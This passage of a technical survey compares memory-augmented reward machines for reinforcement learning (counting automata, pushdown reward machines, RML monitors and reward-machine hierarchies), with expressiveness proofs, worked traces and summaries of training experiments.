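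| delivering | d | not zero | −1 | delivering | 0 |
| delivering | f | zero | 0 | end | 1 |

Every other combination leads to the end state with reward 0. The eight-state machine that counts to three made its errors on the last two traces below.

| Trace | Counter after each event | Reward on f |
|---|---|---|
| ccddf | 1 2 1 0 0 | 1 |
| ccccdddf | 1 2 3 4 3 2 1 1 | 0 |
| ccccddddf | 1 2 3 4 3 2 1 0 0 | 1 |

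This automaton uses no more memory than the task requires. If we ignore the counter in the end state, each reachable configuration corresponds to exactly one Myhill–Nerode class: the empty history, i collections, k deliveries still to make, or no further reward possible.

LetterEnv has no finish event, so the reward for a trace AᴺBCᴺ is due on the last C. The zero test reads the counter before the transition changes it, so it gives the same result for 2 as for 1 and cannot identify the last C. Bester and colleagues add a transition that depends only on the counter and outputs the reward once the counter has reached zero. A designer could also store N − 1 instead of N, so that the counter is already at zero when the last C arrives.

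### Pushdown reward machines

A stack is a list that a machine can read and change only at the top. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione et al.) adds a stack to a reward machine, together with a finite alphabet of stack symbols. At each step, the state, the event and the top symbol determine the reward, the next state and a string of symbols that replaces the top one. An empty string removes the top symbol, and a longer string can add several symbols at once. The machine may also take a silent step, which reads no event, but only when the state and top symbol do not also allow it to read one.

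For the maze task, the machine can push every outward move onto the stack. It marks the first move with a prime so it can recognise the last symbol remaining. After the agent reaches the treasure, each move must be the opposite of the one on top of the stack, and the machine then removes that symbol. The agent earns the reward when the machine removes the primed symbol.

| Move | Label | Stack afterwards, top first | Reward |
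|---|---|---|---|
| up | {u} | u′ | 0 |
| right, to the treasure | {r, t} | r u′ | 0 |
| left | {l} | u′ | 0 |
| down, to the start | {d, x} | empty | 1 |

If the agent moved down immediately after the treasure, the machine would reject the trace, because the top of the stack would be r, whose opposite is left.

A stack with only one kind of symbol above a bottom marker works as a counter. The paper's appendix uses this to convert any counting automaton with one counter into a pushdown reward machine. Each unit on the counter becomes one symbol, and the counter is at zero when the bottom marker is on top. Subtracting a larger number takes several silent steps, because the machine can remove only one symbol at a time.

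### Stored variables

The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) was designed for checking whether running software follows a specification. A specification in RML is a term, similar to a regular expression but with variables and conditions. After each event, a monitor rewrites the term to describe which events may still follow. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* uses the current term as the state of a reward machine. Because a term can contain any whole number, the machine may have infinitely many reachable states.

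Their formula for AᴺBᴺ needs only small changes to describe matched delivery:

- Main = A⟨1⟩
- A⟨n⟩ = c (A⟨n + 1⟩ ∨ D⟨n⟩)
- D⟨n⟩ = if n > 0 then d D⟨n − 1⟩, else f

The symbol ∨ means "or". After the nth collection, the agent may either collect again or start on n deliveries.

| Event | Term afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A⟨1⟩ |
| c | A⟨2⟩ ∨ D⟨1⟩ |
| c | A⟨3⟩ ∨ D⟨2⟩ |
| d | D⟨1⟩ |
| d | D⟨0⟩ |
| f | nothing left to match |

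The monitor also outputs a verdict after each event. For this trace, the verdict is "currently false" until f arrives and then "currently true". "Currently true" means that the trace now satisfies the specification but further events could change that. An event that fits no alternative gives "false". A reward of 1 for "currently true" and 0 for the other verdicts specifies the task.

A variable can also take its value from an event, so the monitor can process "move north by y" for any y without a separate transition for each distance. Terms can also compare numbers, which the zero test cannot do directly. In the threshold task, the agent must go to C after fewer than M observations of A and to D otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that a counting automaton needs M states or counters for this task.

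Counting down avoids this growth. The first A sets the counter to M − 1, and each later A subtracts one until the counter reaches zero. If the counter is zero when B arrives, then N ≥ M; otherwise, N < M. Five states and one counter are therefore enough for any M, because changing M changes only the amount that the first transition adds. RML still makes such a specification easier to write. Donnelly and colleagues leave open exactly which languages RML can describe.

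### What one counter can and cannot do

One counter is also enough for two of the other balanced tasks. When the agent can fetch and return items in any order but must never return more than it has fetched, the counter holds the number of items in the bag. In the equal-totals task, the counter holds the size of the difference between the totals, and the state records which total is larger. Bester's master's thesis uses a version of this task, "Go to A the same number of times as B", as an example of a task that reward machines cannot express.

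The class counts show when a single counter is not enough. If each step changes the counter by at most q and there are no silent steps, the counter is at most qN after N events. A machine with state set U can therefore reach at most |U|(qN + 1) configurations, a bound that grows linearly with N.

Silent steps do not change the rate of growth when there is only one counter. While the counter stays above zero, the state alone determines each silent step, so a long run cycles through the same states. If the cycle raises the counter or leaves it unchanged, the run never ends. If the cycle lowers the counter, the counter falls towards zero. Returning to zero twice in the same state also starts an endless cycle. A run that ends can therefore raise the counter by no more than a fixed amount.

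So one counter cannot specify any task whose number of classes grows faster than linearly. This rules out the mail-and-coffee task, where the number grows quadratically, and the maze and the trays and boxes, where it grows exponentially. A stack can specify the maze, as described above, and the trays and boxes in the same way. The machine pushes each item the agent fetches onto the stack and checks each item the agent returns against the top of the stack.

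### Why mail and coffee defeat a single stack

Counting classes cannot rule out a stack for the mail-and-coffee task, because the task has only 38 classes within ten events and a stack of up to ten symbols of two kinds has 2,047 possible contents. However, a machine has to remove symbols from a stack to read a number stored there, so it can read the number only once. It can push one symbol for each item of mail and remove one for each coffee, but then it has no record of the number left to check the deliveries against.

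This describes only one strategy. The pumping lemma for context-free languages rules out all of them. For every context-free language A there is a number p such that every trace s in A with at least p events splits into s = vwxyz, where

- w and y together contain at least one event,
- wxy contains at most p events,
- vwⁱxyⁱz is in A for every i ≥ 0.

A grammar has finitely many capital letters, so the derivation of a long enough trace must use one of them, say Q, inside another Q. The outer Q produces wxy and the inner Q produces x. Repeating the steps between them adds another w before x and another y after it. In the maze grammar, for example, w can be an outward move and y the opposite move on the way back.

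Suppose that every string of events can occur and that a pushdown reward machine specifies the mail-and-coffee task. Adding a bit that records the latest reward, as in the finite case, turns the machine into a pushdown automaton that accepts {mⁿkⁿgⁿf : n ≥ 1}. Pushdown automata accept only context-free languages, so we can apply the lemma to s = mᵖkᵖgᵖf. We then check what w and y can contain.

If w or y contains f, then i = 2 gives a trace with two f's, which is not in the language. Otherwise w and y consist of m's, k's and g's. They cannot include both an m and a g, because wxy has at most p events and there are p k's between the last m and the first g. So with i = 2, the number of m's or the number of g's stays at p, while at least one of the other numbers rises. The three numbers are no longer equal, so the trace is not in the language. This contradicts the lemma, so no pushdown reward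 machine specifies the task.

A machine with two counters can specify this task. Each item of mail adds one to both counters, each coffee subtracts one from the first, and each delivery subtracts one from the second. Deliveries may begin only when the first counter is at zero.

| Event | m | m | k | k | g | g | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First counter | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second counter | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
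| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The machine needs three working states, for mail, coffee and deliveries, which is also the number in Bester and colleagues' automaton.

Two counters can simulate any computer program, given enough silent steps. On this basis, Bester and colleagues first said that their automata could model rewards in any recursively enumerable language. For such a language, some program confirms every string that belongs but may run forever on a string that does not. The claim is too broad because a reward machine has to output a reward after every event, even if that reward is 0. Bester's thesis restricts the claim to decidable languages, for which some program always halts with the right answer.

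| Task | Sufficient memory |
|---|---|
| Matched delivery | one counter |
| Balanced, any order | one counter |
| Equal totals | one counter |
| Two kinds, reverse order | one stack |
| Maze | one stack |
| Mail and coffee | two counters |

### Storing a path in counters

Two counters can simulate any program, so they can specify the maze task, but their values must grow exponentially with the length of the path. If all four moves are always open, the machine must be in a different configuration after each of the 4ᴺ outward paths of length N. In a machine with two counters and 100 states, some counter must therefore exceed 100,000 on at least one path of 20 moves. Each step changes a counter by only a fixed amount, so the number of silent steps also grows exponentially.

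The automaton in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* stores the path as a number in base 4, with up, down, left and right as the digits 0 to 3. If the first move has place value 1, then "up, right" becomes 0 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 12. Moving right at step ten adds 3 × 4⁹ = 786,432, which the automaton has to build up through repeated small additions.

These values also enlarge the agent's policy, which takes every counter value as an input. For marked palindromes, the policy table must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ for episodes of length n. For a language such as 0ⁿ1ⁿ, the table grows only linearly, whether the machine uses a stack or a counter.

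A stack also has exponentially many possible contents, but learning is easier because the policy may not need the whole stack as input. After the treasure, the top symbol alone determines the right move. With four stack symbols, a policy given only the top symbol has five cases to distinguish, including the empty stack, compared with 1,398,101 for a policy given the whole stack after up to ten moves.

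### Learning experiments

Every training experiment with these machines limited either N or episode length, so the results concern machine size and learning speed and cannot confirm the impossibility proofs.

Over 40 independent trials, Bester and colleagues trained agents in LetterEnv on the task AᴺBCDᴺ and counted the environment steps each method needed to learn a policy that solves it. Their method extends Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state and updates the estimates after every step. After each real step, their method also computes the reward the agent would have received in every other machine state and with every other counter value, and learns from all of these cases. The baselines applied the same idea to ordinary reward machines, with and without extra rewards for progress.

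The agent with the counting automaton needed fewer steps, perhaps partly because it learned one policy while the baselines learned a separate one for each N. The counting method also learned faster on the mail-and-coffee task, over five trials. In a third experiment, the agent had to collect and deliver exactly one item of mail. This task is regular, so it doesn't require counters, and the two approaches performed similarly over ten trials.

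*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* compares four types of agent in LetterEnv and in three mazes. Two used a stack, and the policy saw only the top symbol in one and the full contents in the other. The other two used counters, one with ordinary Q-learning and one with Bester and colleagues' extension of it. At regular intervals during training, Varricchione and colleagues ran ten test episodes and plotted the median reward and the quartiles.

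| Agent | LetterEnv | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 maze | 20 × 20 maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, top symbol | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| Stack, full contents | improved late | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, ordinary Q-learning | improved late | learned | failed | failed |
| Counters, extended Q-learning | learned | failed | failed | failed |

The extended method did well in LetterEnv, where the counter stays small, but failed even in the smallest maze. After each step it learns from every possible counter value, and a maze has exponentially many. The maze episodes also had a wall-clock time limit. Varricchione and colleagues think the counter agents often reached this limit while still updating their counters, so those failures are partly due to computing time.

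An agent sometimes needs to see more than the top of the stack. In another experiment, the stack held between one and five paint symbols, and the agent had to request one unit of soap for each symbol. Five agents, which could see the top one, two, three, four and five symbols respectively, each trained for 500 episodes. Only the agent that could see all five learned the best policy, because the right request depended on the whole count.

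The package-delivery experiment, with four deliveries per training episode and eight per test episode, comes closest to testing generalisation. Agents that split the task into subtasks eventually completed the longer episodes consistently. Agents using ordinary Q-learning improved but did not reach that level.

Donnelly and colleagues ran each method 20 times for each N from 1 to 10 on the task A(N)BCDᴺ, in which the agent reads the number N at the first square. For N up to 3, the RML agents learned faster than counting automata with ordinary Q-learning and slower than those with the extended version. The methods also used different rewards, so the differences in speed may not be due to the type of memory alone. For example, completing the task earned 100 with RML, while the counting automata gave 1 for each step of progress.

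The counting automata failed above N = 3 because their designers had defined events only for the numbers 1 to 3. The counters could hold larger values. Adding one event and one transition for each further number would let the automata handle numbers up to 10, and even a finite reward machine with 32 states could specify the whole experiment. RML has a real advantage when the numbers have no upper limit, because no finite list of events can include them all.

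Another comparison fixed N at 1 and trained agents for 1,000 episodes. Agents that could see the monitor's current term learned the task, while agents in RMLGym, an earlier system that hides the term, did not learn the task reliably. Without the term, an agent next to C cannot tell whether it has already visited A and B, so the same move sometimes earns a reward and sometimes a penalty.

### Extensions that add no unbounded memory

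Some other extensions add less counting power than their names suggest. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces event labels with conditions on the environment state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". This removes the need for a labelling function, but the machine still has finitely many states and stores no numbers. Like a general reward machine, it can check whether a bag is empty if the environment state includes the bag's contents, but it cannot keep an unlimited tally itself. The paper's experiments use fixed sequences of places to visit.

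Krug and Neider also describe an earlier formalism of the same name, by Zhou and Li, in which conditions can refer to the whole trajectory. Such a condition could itself count collections and deliveries and compare the totals, so the machine would hardly need its states.

*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proposes machines whose rewards can depend on numeric features. For example, an agent can receive −d at each step, where d is its distance from the target. If d has no upper limit, such a machine can output infinitely many reward values, which a simple reward machine cannot. But the environment supplies d, and the machine moves between a finite number of states according to yes-or-no features such as "d = 0". It has nowhere to store a count from earlier in the episode.

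In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one machine call another, with a call stack to record where to resume when the second finishes. A machine cannot call itself, either directly or through other machines, so each machine appears on the stack at most once. This limits the stack's height and leaves only finitely many configurations. They prove that an ordinary reward machine can reproduce any such hierarchy, although it may need exponentially many more states.

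This makes hierarchies useful for large but bounded counts. Suppose the first machine waits for two collections, and each later machine calls the one before it twice. Ten machines with three states each can then count to 1,024, while a single machine needs 1,025 states. Hierarchies can also be faster to learn. For a task of making a bucket and then milking a cow, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues learned a hierarchy in 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 3.2 seconds for an equivalent single machine using the same method.

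Recursion would remove the bound. A machine that reads c, optionally calls itself, and then reads d would accept cⁿdⁿ for every n ≥ 1, because the stack would hold one unfinished call for each item still to be delivered.
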